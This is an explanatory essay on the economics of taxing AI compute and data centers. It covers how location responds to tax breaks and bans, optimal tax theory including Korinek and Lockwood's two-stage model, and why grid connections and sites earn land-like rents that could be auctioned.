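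The 2 percent figure is probably too low for new AI sites, because construction spending excludes servers, which make up most of what the exemption covers. By Epoch AI's cost estimates, a 7 percent exemption on the equipment alone would be worth about 15 percent of the construction cost. That is still small compared with the value of getting power a year earlier, but it is enough for a company to bargain over.

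In later work on the same project, estimates of job gains depended heavily on which counties were compared. In May 2026 Bahar and Wright estimated that a typical county gained about 4,400 private-sector jobs within six years of its first large data center. For the updated Brookings brief, they expanded the dataset to about 1,500 facilities and compared counties that got a data center with counties where developers had announced one and then canceled it. The estimated gain fell to roughly 100 to 200 jobs. Data center counties had been growing faster than others before any data center arrived. The but-for estimates have the same problem, and nobody has yet compared built and canceled projects to estimate a but-for share.

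### The industry's evidence

Data center companies say taxes matter a great deal. For JLARC's 2019 study, company representatives ranked incentives among their top four location factors, and all of them said the exemption had decided their choice between sites with similar costs. For JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), company representatives all said that letting the exemption expire in 2035 would make it harder to attract new data centers and keep existing ones. Companies compare sites by the cost of owning them for 15 to 20 years, so the 2035 expiry already affects their decisions.

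ProPublica reported that Yahoo and Microsoft halted expansions in central Washington State after officials ruled that they didn't qualify for a tax deferral for rural manufacturers. The governor then proposed a sales tax rebate for rural data centers in 2008. According to Justice and Shepherd, when Apple was choosing between Virginia and North Carolina in 2009 and seemed to favor Virginia, North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple chose North Carolina. These cases show that large companies will stop work or switch sites during a negotiation. But a company that would have built anyway also has a reason to stop work if doing so might win it a tax break.

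Some in the industry go further and claim that nobody builds large data centers in states that tax the equipment, but there is at least one large exception. California has no sales tax exemption for data centers, yet Hardee and colleagues list Silicon Valley among the three markets that grew faster than Atlanta from 2015 to 2020. Silicon Valley has customers nearby, however, and its sites are small beside the new AI campuses in Texas. The claim may be closer to true for those campuses, which can go almost anywhere with power. Even if it were true, it would prove little about whether exemptions attract data centers. By 2019, 28 states had an exemption and five charged no sales tax, so a developer choosing a state at random would have picked one of them two times out of three. More states have added breaks since, and the states that want data centers are also the ones that pass exemptions.

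### When counties raise the rate

Besides sales tax, which applies once at purchase, Virginia's counties tax the value of computer equipment every year at rates they set themselves. Loudoun County, the center of the Northern Virginia cluster, has long charged more than $4 per $100 of value. Henrico County, near Richmond, cut its rate to 40 cents to attract data centers. Henrico did attract Facebook, but Loudoun still has far more data centers. Loudoun's early lead in fiber connections evidently outweighed a tax rate ten times as high.

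Two counties have since reversed course. Prince William raised its rate from $2.15 to $3.70 in 2024, and Henrico went from $0.40 to $2.60 in 2025. The Henrico increase costs owners about as much as losing a sales tax exemption. If the county taxes equipment on a value that falls evenly over five years, the owner pays the extra 2.2 percent on 100 percent of the purchase price in the first year, then on 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent, for a total of 6.6 percent of the price. Counties often start from a lower share of the purchase price, which could halve this total. At 6.6 percent, Henrico would lose a little over a quarter of its new equipment purchases if the elasticity is 4, and about 85 percent if it is 13.

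Neither county offers a clean test so far. Henrico began requiring a special permit for new data centers within weeks of raising the rate, so either change could explain a drop in projects there. In Prince William, the largest proposal was the Digital Gateway, a campus of about 2,100 acres. A judge voided its rezoning in August 2025 because of faults in the public notice, and the developers appealed. They were still spending money to try to build in the county more than a year after the tax increase, and the obstacle was land use. That is one project, but it fits the pattern of companies caring more about approved land with power than about the tax rate. Equipment purchases at existing sites over the next few years would be better evidence of the tax's effect, because owners can cut that spending without abandoning a building.

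### The 2021 mining ban

Bans push operators to move far more strongly than any of these taxes do. The best-documented case is cryptocurrency mining, in which owners of specialized chips compete to add records to a network such as Bitcoin's and earn new coins. China had more mining than any other country. In May 2021 its central government called for a crackdown, and over the next few weeks provinces ordered mines to close. In September the central bank and other agencies confirmed a nationwide ban.

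The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tracks where Bitcoin miners are, using location data from mining pools, in which miners combine their computing power. It put China's share of Bitcoin's computing power at 44 percent in May 2021 and zero in July. The US share rose from 17 percent in April to 35 percent in August, and Kazakhstan's rose from 8 to 18 percent. The network's total computing power fell by more than a third in June and returned to its earlier level by the end of the year, with the recovery coming from both machines that owners shipped out of China and new machines elsewhere.

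China's share then reappeared, at about 22 percent in September 2021, which the Cambridge researchers took as a sign of substantial underground mining. Miners had probably used foreign internet addresses to hide their location during the summer, so some who seemed to have left never did. The ban drove out at least half of China's share within months and pushed much of the rest underground.

Like cryptocurrency mining, AI computing uses a lot of power and relies on chips with short lives. AI training, like mining, also doesn't need to be near customers. But mining is much easier to move. A mining machine costs a few thousand dollars, works alone, and can run in a shed with fans and a modest internet connection. It can also switch off for hours without harm, so miners could look for spare cheap power anywhere. An AI rack is far more expensive, needs a building designed for it, and often needs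 liquid cooling. For training, it must work with thousands of other racks over a fast network.

Bitcoin miners also had an unusual incentive to relocate. Bitcoin pays out roughly the same number of coins however many machines are running, so when China's miners went offline, everyone still running earned more. AI has a weaker version of this incentive, since a shortage of capacity raises the price of renting chips. The few months that miners took to resume elsewhere are best read as a lower limit on how long owners of AI data centers would take after a similar ban.

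### Limits on new data centers

Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore restricted new data centers and left existing ones running, which is closer to what American communities are now doing.

In late 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told the grid operator to consider where each proposed data center would be and whether it could supply its own power, which in practice closed Dublin to new connections. Data centers' share of Irish electricity still rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024, according to the country's statistics office, because companies were filling sites that already had connections. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a policy that lets data centers connect if they provide enough generation or storage of their own.

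The Dutch government paused approvals for the largest data centers in 2022 and later allowed them only in two areas in the north of the country. Meta dropped its plan for a large campus at Zeewolde the same year, after opposition in parliament and the town.

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and reopened in 2022, awarding only about 80 megawatts to four operators in a first round. Developers went across the strait to the Malaysian state of Johor, where data center capacity grew from around 10 megawatts in 2021 to several hundred by 2025. This is the clearest case of a limit pushing construction over a national border, though the border was only a few miles from the customers. Johor also had land and power that Singapore lacked, so some of the growth would probably have come without the pause.

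Data center moratoriums in the United States are mostly local. Brookings counted more than 100 communities with moratoriums in 2026, and legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of the year. A company blocked by a moratorium in one county can usually apply in the next if the same power lines reach it. The 52 canceled projects in Bahar and Wright's data could in principle show how often companies do this, but their brief uses the projects only as a comparison group and doesn't trace where the investment went.

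Under a national pause, companies could not simply build in the next county. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed one in March 2026, to last until Congress passes laws on AI safety, worker protection and the environment. Companies would have to wait or look for power in countries with much smaller grids than the US. If they responded as companies did in Ireland, they would also spend the first few years filling the sites they already had.

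## What does optimal tax theory say about taxing compute?

How strongly companies respond to a tax also affects whether a government should charge it. Economists look for taxes that raise the money a government needs with the least waste. The waste is whatever people give up to avoid paying. The payment itself isn't waste, because the government can spend it on something useful. Suppose a data center would earn its owner $3 million a year after all costs, and a state charges $5 million a year. The owner cancels the project, the state collects nothing, and the $3 million is lost. Economists call this a distortion. The loss tends to grow with the square of the tax rate, so doubling the rate roughly quadruples the loss.

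### Tax what responds least

In the 1920s the economist A. C. Pigou asked the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey which rates a government should choose if it can tax only goods. Ramsey concluded in 1927 that the taxes should cut purchases of every good by the same proportion. In the simplest case, which Stiglitz, in *In Praise of Frank Ramsey's Contribution to the Theory of Taxation*, sets out, the best rate on each good is proportional to

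1 / (elasticity of demand) + 1 / (elasticity of supply)

The first term is large for goods that people keep buying at almost any price, and the second is large for goods that sellers keep supplying at almost any price. The rule doesn't account for fairness, because Ramsey assumed everyone was identical. A government that followed it would put its highest taxes on food and other things poor households can't do without.

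The best tax rate on compute depends on how far ahead the government looks. Chips already in racks will keep running even if their owners earn much less, so the elasticity of supply over one year might be 0.1. Over five years, owners have to replace most of those chips, and the elasticity might be 10. With an elasticity of demand of 1, the formula gives a rate of 11 over one year and 1.1 over five. These elasticities are only illustrative. The longer horizon is the better guide because a tax usually stays in force for years and companies plan around it.

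### Leave the inputs alone

Companies buy most compute to make something else, such as a drug or an insurance policy. Diamond and Mirrlees proved in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971) that under certain conditions the best tax system has no taxes on intermediate goods, the things firms sell to one another.

Suppose an insurer can process a batch of claims with $100 of compute or $110 of clerical work. A 20 percent tax on compute raises the first price to $120, so the insurer switches to clerical work. The government collects nothing, and the job now uses $110 of resources instead of $100. If the government taxed insurance policies instead, the insurer would keep the cheaper method and the government would collect revenue. The tax on compute keeps a clerk employed, but in Diamond and Mirrlees's model the government can help the clerk at lower cost through taxes and subsidies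 on what people buy and earn.

They applied the same reasoning to trade. A country too small to affect world prices should put no tariff on imported intermediate goods, but should tax imports that go straight to consumers at the same rate as domestic goods. For AI, that would mean taxing a household's chatbot subscription at the same rate whether the chips running it are in Ohio or Norway, and not taxing the chips themselves.

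The proof only works if there are no untaxed profits. Diamond and Mirrlees assumed that private firms compete and have constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Such firms earn nothing above their costs, so a tax on their inputs ends up entirely in the prices of final goods. The AI industry fits the assumption of competition poorly because a few companies dominate both chips and leading models.

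Stiglitz and the economist Partha Dasgupta showed that when a government can't fully tax profits, taxing an input can be a worthwhile substitute. For example, a government that can't tax oil companies' profits may do well to tax petrol more heavily than it otherwise would. This is the best theoretical argument for taxing compute now, but it holds only if the tax falls on profits and the government has no better way to tax them.

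### The normal return on capital

Chips and data centers are also capital, and economists have separate reasons not to tax its normal return. The first comes from a 1976 theorem by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz. A tax on the return to saving in effect taxes later spending more heavily than current spending. Someone who saves $1,000 at 6 percent has $5,743 after 30 years. If a tax takes a third of the return each year, they have $3,243, or 44 percent less. Over ten years, the same tax leaves them with 17 percent less.

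Atkinson and Stiglitz showed that, under fairly broad conditions, taxing some purchases more heavily than others is wasteful, because a progressive tax on earnings can achieve the same redistribution with less economic loss. The main condition is that how much people work doesn't change which goods they prefer. The result also applies to taxing later purchases more heavily than earlier ones. It is less useful as a guide to policy if AI leaves few earnings to tax.

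The second reason comes from Christophe Chamley (1986) and Kenneth Judd (1985), who concluded that the best tax on capital falls to zero in the long run. Their result became a standard argument against taxing capital. Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, showed that the conclusion doesn't follow even from Chamley's and Judd's own models.

In Judd's main model, workers save nothing, capitalists own all the wealth, and the government taxes capital to support the workers. Judd's proof took for granted that the economy settles into a steady state in which everyone still consumes something. Straub and Werning found that whether it does depends on the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people shift their spending between years when the return on saving changes:

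- If it is below 1, the best tax rises over time to a high level and stays there.
- If it is above 1, the best tax does fall to zero, but this can take centuries.
- If it is exactly 1, and the government gives capitalists' welfare no weight, the best policy settles at a yearly tax on wealth of 1 − *β*, where *β* is the weight people put on next year's wellbeing compared with this year's.

With a *β* of 0.95, the tax in the last case is 5 percent of wealth a year, which is more than the entire return on an asset that earns 4 percent.

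The high tax in the first case works because capitalists save more when they learn that future taxes will rise. They do this if they are reluctant to shift spending between years (an elasticity below 1), and their extra saving raises wages and tax revenue in the meantime. According to Straub and Werning, economists widely consider an elasticity below 1 the more plausible case. Their result still gives little support to a state or country that wants to tax data centers, because capitalists in Judd's model cannot move their capital abroad to escape the tax.

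### What a tax does to the cost of a chip

The yearly cost of using a piece of equipment, which economists call its user cost, is

price × (required return + depreciation + tax)

Suppose a $3 million rack loses 20 percent of its value each year and its owner requires a 10 percent return. Without a tax, the rack has to earn $900,000 in its first year, on top of running costs. A yearly tax of 5 percent of the rack's value adds $150,000, which raises this user cost by a sixth and equals half of the owner's required return.

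The payments shrink by 20 percent a year along with the rack's value. Discounted at 10 percent, they are worth $500,000 on the day of purchase, the same as a sales tax of nearly 17 percent. The sales tax exemptions that states use to compete are worth about 7 percent of the purchase price. The same tax rate raises the user cost of long-lived assets by a larger percentage. For a building that loses 3 percent of its value a year, the user cost rises from 13 percent to 18 percent of the price, an increase of 38 percent.

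Who bears the tax changes over time. In the first year the number of racks is fixed. Customers would pay more only if there were fewer racks to rent, so the rent stays at $900,000. The owner pays the whole $150,000 and earns 5 percent instead of 10. Switching the rack off would lose the owner far more, so no computing is lost and the tax seems ideal for that year.

After that, nobody replaces old racks for a return of 5 percent when they need 10. Capacity shrinks until the rent reaches $1,050,000, and from then on customers bear the tax. If every 1 percent rise in price cuts demand by 1 percent, capacity ends up about 14 percent smaller. Shrinking that much takes about eight months if depreciation is 20 percent and no racks are replaced. In a boom, capacity may keep growing, only more slowly than it would have without the tax, and the rent can reach the new level sooner.

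A chip maker with a large profit margin might absorb some of the tax to protect its sales. To cancel the tax completely, it would have to cut the rack's price by 14 percent, to $2.57 million, since 35 percent of that is again $900,000. It would have little reason to do this for one state's tax, but more if the tax covered most of the world's buyers.

### One place that taxes alone

The example so far assumes that the tax applies everywhere. Suppose instead that a small open economy, one that trades freely and is too small to affect world prices, introduces the 5 percent tax on its own. This is a source-based tax, which a government charges where production happens and not where the customers are. Customers won't pay more than $900,000 a rack because they can rent compute elsewhere at that price, and investors won't accept less than the 10 percent they can earn elsewhere, so the tax has to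 fall on whatever can't leave.

When one government taxes equipment that companies could put elsewhere, the burden in most industries falls mainly on workers, whose wages fall when they have less equipment to use. Data centers employ few people, so more of the burden falls on the owners of sites. Suppose a campus with 1,000 racks would owe $150 million a year in tax. One location is worth $200 million a year more to the company than the next best, because it offers cheaper power sooner. Without the tax, the landowner and other local suppliers could bargain for up to all of that advantage. With the tax, at most $50 million is left for them, but the company still builds there. If the location's advantage is worth only $100 million, the company builds elsewhere and the government collects nothing. A government acting alone can therefore collect up to about as much as its location's advantage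 is worth to the company, whichever part of the data center it taxes.

### Korinek and Lockwood's first stage

In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask how far these results hold if AI takes over most work. They consider two stages. In the first, labor contributes less and less to production, but people still consume most of what the economy makes. In the second, autonomous AI systems produce most of the output and use a growing share of it for their own purposes.

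They begin with how much a government can raise from wages. In their model, the most that any labor tax can bring in, as a share of output, is

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

where *α* is capital's share of income and *ε* measures how strongly hours of work respond to pay after tax. Suppose *ε* is 0.5. If capital gets a third of income, the ceiling is 50 percent of output. If capital gets 90 percent, it is under 10 percent. All US taxes together come to about 25 percent of output, and on these assumptions a labor tax could no longer raise that much once labor's share fell below about 29 percent.

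A consumption tax would become the main source of revenue instead. A constant consumption tax of 25 percent takes the same amount as a 20 percent tax on wages combined with a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth, because under the consumption tax $125 from either source buys $100 of goods. It doesn't discourage saving, since it taxes spending at the same rate this year and in ten years. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States could replace all its taxes with a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent.

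In one model, a government can replace any tax on capital income with a higher consumption tax and leave at least some people better off and nobody worse off. The proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that their ability to earn doesn't change over time. Someone who can't borrow or save would bear the higher consumption tax without gaining from the higher return on savings. Consumption taxes also have practical limits, such as evasion and people doing more for themselves at home. Where such limits hold the rate down and ownership of capital is very unequal, Korinek and Lockwood find that some tax on capital is worthwhile.

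Korinek and Lockwood classify compute as reproducible capital, because companies can always make more chips. A tax on owning compute is therefore a capital tax, and in the first stage it would be at most a fallback. In a shorter article on the same research, they compare taxing compute to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Token taxes, which apply to AI output, suit the first stage better if only the final consumer pays them. They would introduce compute taxes mainly in the second stage, and even then would exempt AI development.

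### Fixed factors, and capital that only looks fixed

In the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing fixed factors, which nobody can produce more of. Their examples include undeveloped land, radio spectrum, and orbital slots for satellites.

Their Proposition 5 covers an economy that produces with ordinary capital and a fixed factor. If the government can't raise consumption taxes as far as it would like, it should raise the tax on the fixed factor until owning more of it is no longer associated with being better off. Technically, the covariance between people's holdings and the value to them of an extra dollar should be zero. This condition includes no efficiency loss because the supply of the fixed factor doesn't respond to the tax.

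They also consider a government that can't tell the two apart and so must tax both at one rate. The best rate is then higher than it would be for capital alone, because part of the tax falls on something whose supply can't change in response. This applies to a county that levies a single property tax on a whole data center campus, but it justifies only a slightly higher rate if undeveloped land is 1 to 3 percent of the cost. The best rate therefore depends partly on how much of a data center has a fixed supply, as land does.

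Korinek and Lockwood warn governments against heavy taxes on capital that only appears fixed in the short run. Even rare earth deposits, which some computing hardware needs, are only partly fixed, because investment can uncover more. They also distinguish true rents from quasi-rents, which look like surplus once an investment has been made but were needed to motivate it. For example, the rack in its first year keeps running under the tax, so its whole $900,000 seems possible to tax away without harm, but investment in the next rack depends on investors expecting that income. A government that promises to tax only existing racks has to convince investors that it will keep that promise.

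### The second stage: harvesting AI

In the second stage, consumption taxes miss much of the economy because AI systems reinvest what they earn or spend it on their own goals. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's task to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now means less growth later.

Korinek and Lockwood model a single AI entity that owns all capital. Each year it turns capital *K* into *AK*, which includes the old capital that hasn't worn out. It spends part of this on its own purposes, which the government can't tax and which don't benefit people. The government takes a share *τ* of the remainder for people to live on, and the rest becomes next year's capital. They assume the entity has logarithmic utility, a common simplification under which it spends the same share of output whatever the tax rate.

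People also have logarithmic utility and discount each future year by *β*. Leaving out everything that the tax doesn't affect, their welfare is

ln *τ* / (1 − *β*) + *β* ln(1 − *τ*) / (1 − *β*)²

The first term is the gain from a larger share of the harvest every year, and the second is the loss from slower growth. The sum is highest when *τ* = 1 − *β*, so the best tax equals the human discount rate (Proposition 6), commonly estimated at around 4 percent. This rate doesn't depend on how productive or patient the AI is.

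Korinek and Lockwood call this a capital income tax, but it falls on nearly the whole stock of capital, because the taxed amount includes the capital that hasn't worn out. If $100 of capital becomes $120 after the entity's own spending, the tax takes $4.80, or 24 percent of the growth. If the $100 becomes only $104, the tax takes $4.16, which is slightly more than the growth, so the capital begins to shrink. With a less convenient form of utility, the best rate also depends on productivity. If people's intertemporal elasticity is 0.5 and the capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax, the best rate is about 11 percent, which takes nearly two thirds of the growth.

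Straub and Werning's case with an elasticity of 1 has the same formula, 1 − *β*, for a similar reason. In both models, capital owners save a constant share whatever the tax, and people who own nothing depend on a government that draws on someone else's savings.

The model includes neither wages nor a second country. It gives the AI entity's wellbeing no weight and assumes that the government can measure and tax everything the entity holds. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that the entity could also stand for a few owners so rich that more consumption is worth almost nothing to them. If the capital can move to a place without the tax, the government's trade-off is no longer just between harvesting now and later, and the 4 percent figure is of little use for estimating what one country could charge.

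### Should governments tax compute before then?

Several economists and think tanks argue against a compute tax for the foreseeable future. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, relies mainly on Diamond and Mirrlees. Compute is used in weather forecasting, fraud detection and medical imaging, so a tax on it raises the cost of all of them. Albrecht also expects the tax to be hard to define. If the law covers only the training of language models, companies can relabel their work to avoid it, and if it is broad enough to prevent that, it may cover the graphics chip in a gaming computer.

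Albrecht goes further and raises the possibility of a subsidy. The industry may learn to make chips more cheaply with each one a manufacturer produces, and AI users may come up with inventions that benefit others. But Albrecht doubts that anyone knows enough to design such a subsidy, and notes that Nvidia may already capture most of the gains from its own learning.

The argument about inputs is the strongest of these, and it weakens only to the extent that AI profits escape other taxes. Albrecht's use of Chamley and Judd is less convincing. Albrecht says their result holds even in the short run, but Chamley and Judd claimed only that the tax on capital should eventually reach zero, and Straub and Werning have shown that even this often fails to hold.

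Albrecht quotes Korinek's view that a compute tax would raise little money. A rough calculation supports this. If the United States had 30 gigawatts of AI data centers, with $26 billion of equipment per gigawatt, all of it new, a 5 percent tax would bring in $39 billion a year. The federal government collects more than $5 trillion a year, so the tax would offset a fall of about 1 percent in its receipts from labor.

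The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, disputes the premise that machines are taking over labor's share of income. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* acknowledges that labor's share has fallen, but says the gains went to housing and to self-employment, which is largely another kind of work, and not to productive capital such as machinery and software. The Cato Institute (2026) rejects the whole account, including the idea that the tax code favors capital. Korinek and Lockwood, on the other side, say that labor's share has declined in recent decades and that many economists expect AI to speed this up.

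These positions conflict less than they seem to. If ITIF is right, a compute tax would miss those who have gained so far, mostly owners of housing. But past gains are a poor guide to the next decade, because companies built most AI data centers only recently.

ITIF adds that tax revenue would fall only if labor's share, now about 57 percent, dropped by 5 percentage points in a single year. That bar is too high. If the share fell by one point a year for 15 years, revenue might never fall from one year to the next, but it would grow more slowly than the economy. Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* cites estimates by economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo that put the effective tax rate at around 25 percent on labor and 5 percent on equipment and software. At those rates, moving 15 percent of output from wages to machines would cost the government 3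 percent of output, about an eighth of all US tax revenue.

The same estimates lead some people to favor taxing compute now. Ginn's *Don't Tax Capital—Or Compute*, which opposes the idea, treats the investor John Arnold as the main advocate of moving taxes from labor to compute so that ordinary voters see some benefit from AI. But Restrepo told the Wall Street Journal that he saw no reason to raise the cost of everything that uses compute.

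Legislators can narrow the gap without a new tax. If a company can immediately deduct the full price of a $100 chip from its taxable profit, a 21 percent profit tax rate means the deduction saves it $21 up front, and the government later takes 21 percent of what the chip earns. The company's rate of return is unchanged, so the normal return goes untaxed. If the company can also deduct the interest on a loan for the chip, the government is subsidizing the purchase. Ending one of those deductions would remove a tax preference for machines without singling out AI. According to Albrecht, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson also wants to correct the tax code's bias against labor.

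Trammell and Patel challenge the theory more directly. Economists usually expect a tax on machines to hurt workers, because better equipment raises their wages. But if robots and AI can do every job without people, having fewer machines no longer lowers wages. According to TaxProf Blog's summary, Albrecht replied that the usual view holds until robots have completely taken over. Korinek and Lockwood would agree about the timing, since they too expect capital to keep raising wages until the second stage.

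Another worry is that consumption taxes will shrink along with wages. Jason Huxley, a British engineer and Green Party member, argues in a blog post, *Why Brookings Gets AI Taxation Wrong*, that unemployed people buy less, so the replacement tax would fail just when governments need it. The worry is justified if the owners of AI save or reinvest what workers used to spend, which is the problem Korinek and Lockwood's second stage addresses. If the owners spend it, the tax base survives. Huxley would tax the electricity that data centers use, which he says falls outside the choice between taxing capital and taxing consumption. But electricity is an input to production, so Diamond and Mirrlees's argument applies to it as well.

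### Taxes that are meant to change behavior

The arguments so far concern taxes for raising revenue. A Pigouvian tax instead charges people for harm they do to others. The right rate is the cost of the harm from one more unit of the activity, and this applies to inputs and mobile capital as much as to anything else. If a data center raises its neighbors' electricity bills by $2 million a year and doesn't pay for it, charging it that amount removes a distortion instead of adding one. Korinek and Lockwood leave such taxes out of their analysis.

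A revenue tax works best when nobody changes their behavior, whereas a corrective tax is meant to change it. The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson has called a compute tax "a sensible policy lever" for slowing automation, so the lost investment that worries Albrecht is part of the purpose. But if American companies rent the same computing from Canada or Brazil, the jobs are still lost to automation. A tax on local harm has less of this problem, because a data center that leaves stops using local water and power.

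In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue for taxing AI now to correct harms, compensate the people who bear them, and pay for oversight. They stress that the tax base has to match the harm. A tax on electricity use encourages efficient chips and software. A tax on reserved grid capacity encourages companies to request only the power they will use, which matters because other customers may end up paying for lines that a utility built for demand that never came. Ohio addresses this through electricity rates that make large data centers pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years. None of these measures requires a tax on the chips themselves.

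Korinek and Stiglitz have proposed a corrective argument that does apply to chips and robots. Companies that choose labor-replacing technology ignore its effect on other people's wages, so a tax could steer them toward tools that make workers more productive. Such a tax makes sense only while redistribution through ordinary taxes is costly and workers still have skills worth building on. A compute tax to protect workers would therefore have to come before labor loses most of its value, well before the stage in which Korinek and Lockwood would tax compute for revenue.

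## How much of a data center is like land?

Korinek and Lockwood would tax fixed factors heavily, and their leading example is undeveloped land. Most of a data center is unlike land because people can make more of it. But a data center also needs things whose supply can't be increased quickly, such as a connection to a crowded grid, and the case for taxing those is stronger than the case for taxing chips.

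### Why a land tax stays with the landowner

The English economist David Ricardo explained in 1817 why some land earns more than other land. Suppose the worst field being farmed yields 100 sacks of wheat, and a better field yields 150 for the same work. Farmers will compete for the better field until its rent reaches 50 sacks, which its owner collects without having done anything. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), the American writer Henry George argued that governments should collect this rent and abolish other taxes. His followers still call themselves Georgists, and most of them want a land value tax, a yearly charge on the value of a site without its buildings.

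Suppose a site rents for $1 million a year and investors expect a return of 5 percent. It sells for $20 million. The government then introduces a yearly tax of 5 percent of the site's value. A buyer now needs 10 percent of the price each year, half for the tax and half for the return, so the price falls to $10 million. The tenant still pays $1 million, of which the government gets $500,000. With a rent of *R*, a required return of *i* and a tax rate of *t*, the price is

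*R* / (*i* + *t*)

and the government collects a share *t* / (*i* + *t*) of the rent. A 20 percent tax would collect 80 percent of it, and the site would sell for $4 million.

The owner can't pass the tax on, because the tenant was already paying as much as anyone would bid and the tax doesn't take any sites off the market. Whoever owns the site when the government announces the tax loses $10 million. Someone who buys it the next day pays half the old price and earns the usual 5 percent.

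Unlike land, servers have to be manufactured, so companies respond to a tax on them by buying fewer until rents rise enough to cover the tax.

A 2007 reform in Denmark made it possible to test the prediction about land prices. Denmark taxes land separately from buildings, and the reform merged municipalities, which changed the land tax rate by different amounts in different places. The economists Anne Kristine Høj, Mads Rahbek Jørgensen and Poul Schou found that house prices moved by about the full value of all future tax changes.

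### Sorting the parts

A part of a data center behaves like land if cutting what its owner earns from it would not eventually reduce its supply.

| Part | Can anyone make more of it? | What its income is |
|---|---|---|
| Site | No, though other sites may do as well | Rent |
| Grid connection and place in the queue | Not for several years | Rent for the holder, above the cost of the lines |
| Water rights | Hardly, where users already claim the whole river | Rent, usually small |
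| Power contract | Only by building new power plants | Rent if it locks in cheap power from an old plant; mostly normal return if it pays for a new one |
| Building shell, cooling and electrical equipment | Yes, in about two years | Normal return; quasi-rent once built |
| Chips | Yes | Normal return; quasi-rent once installed |

The site is the part of a data center most clearly like land. *Don't Reject Data Centers. Negotiate Harder*, an article in the Georgist newsletter Progress and Poverty, reports that one plot in Loudoun County, Virginia, recently sold for $6 million an acre, about 25 times the average price that Phillips-Robins and colleagues use. The land is valuable because of the fiber, substations and other data centers around it, and the seller usually built none of those. Even at that price, a company that put 100 megawatts on 20 acres would pay $120 million for the land, about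 3 percent of the total project cost implied by Epoch AI's estimates.

Power contracts are harder to classify. A company that signed a 15-year contract before prices rose now pays less than its rivals for the same electricity. That gain looks like rent, but it is also the reward for committing early, and power plant developers need customers who commit early. The owners of old plants earn a clearer rent, because they were paid much more for capacity they would have provided anyway. In the largest US grid, PJM, electricity suppliers paid $14.7 billion in 2025 to guarantee future capacity, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026).

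Chips can earn far more than a normal return during a shortage, but the excess is quasi-rent, because companies buy chips partly in the hope of earning it.

### Grid capacity is the closest thing to land

Grid operators in Britain and most of the United States have long granted connections in the order that people applied, for very little money. This worked well enough when there was spare capacity. Now a connection is worth far more than it costs, and whoever applied first keeps the difference. *The End of the Grid's Gold Rush Era*, a paper about power plants, describes the same policy as creating "economic rent" for the first generator in line.

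Cheap places in the queue for a grid connection also attract applicants who may never build anything. According to Ofgem, the British energy regulator, the queue of projects that want to draw power grew from 41 to 125 gigawatts in under a year, to more than twice the country's peak demand. Data centers account for at least 80 gigawatts of it. The UK government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026) attributes the growth to a market failure, in which the low cost of a place in the queue doesn't reflect its scarcity value.

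Boswall's *The Value of Connection* tries to put a price on that scarcity. Using the accounts of two British operators, Vantage and Equinix, it estimates that a data center earns £1.0 to £1.2 million a year per megawatt of connection, before interest, tax and depreciation. Boswall adds £0.6 million for the cost of money tied up in a finished building that is waiting for power, and assumes that four or five bidders would compete for each connection. This gives a price of about £1.3 million per megawatt for each year of earlier connection. At that price, the government would raise £2.6 billion by auctioning one gigawatt that became available two years early.

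This is probably much too high as an estimate of rent. The owner of a finished building pays for its financing whether or not the power is on, so a year's delay costs only the lost earnings, and adding the £0.6 million financing cost counts the same loss twice. Most of the earnings also go toward paying for the building. Boswall puts the investment at about £11 million per megawatt, and paying that back over 20 years at 5.5 percent takes about £0.9 million a year. That leaves roughly £0.2 million a year of rent, or nothing if the rate is 8 percent.

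However, developers' spending to get around the queue suggests that the rent is real. Boswall reports that they pay £2 to £5 million per megawatt for private power lines, or £0.17 to £0.42 million a year on the same terms.

The grid connection of a 100-megawatt site earns a rent of £20 million a year, at £0.2 million per megawatt. Land at Phillips-Robins and colleagues' average price costs less than $4 million a year, at 6 percent. Together they come to around 4 percent of the site's yearly capital cost, using Epoch AI's figures. AI companies in a hurry might pay more for a connection. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs a US site of this size $543 million, or about $47 million a year when spread over 20 years. If the connection's rent were that high, the share that behaves like land would be closer to 7 percent. The share could be higher still in places such as Northern Virginia,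 where a site that skips a seven-year queue gains more than one year.

Unlike land, grid capacity can grow, and the rent shrinks as utilities build more lines. If a government took all the income from new lines, nobody would build them. But the company at the front of the queue for a grid connection didn't build the grid, so charging it the scarcity value doesn't reduce capacity, provided that the utility still recovers its costs.

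### Auctions and capacity charges

An auction collects this rent without anyone having to estimate it. In American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?*, Travis Kavulla, a former state utility regulator, proposes regular "open seasons," which gas pipeline companies already use. The grid company would publish a plan for the capacity it could add in an area, and data center companies would make binding bids for the right to draw a set number of megawatts. The grid company would pick the combination of bids worth the most per megawatt after the cost of the new lines. Any money above that cost would reduce other customers' bills. Winners could sell their rights but would lose them if they didn't use them.

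Works in Progress compares auctions to tradable fishing quotas. Boats used to race to catch a season's fish in a few days, but after quotas were introduced, they went to the boats that could use them best. Auctions would also reveal information that developers have and officials lack, such as whether neighbors are likely to object.

Auction revenue depends on competition. Boswall notes that Britain's sale of mobile phone spectrum in 2000 drew 13 bidders for five licenses and raised €650 per person. Switzerland sold the equivalent licenses to four bidders for €20 per person. Many substations might attract only one or two serious developers, so an auction there would bring in little more than the reserve price. A government that profits from scarcity has less reason to end it, which is one advantage of using the surplus to lower bills.

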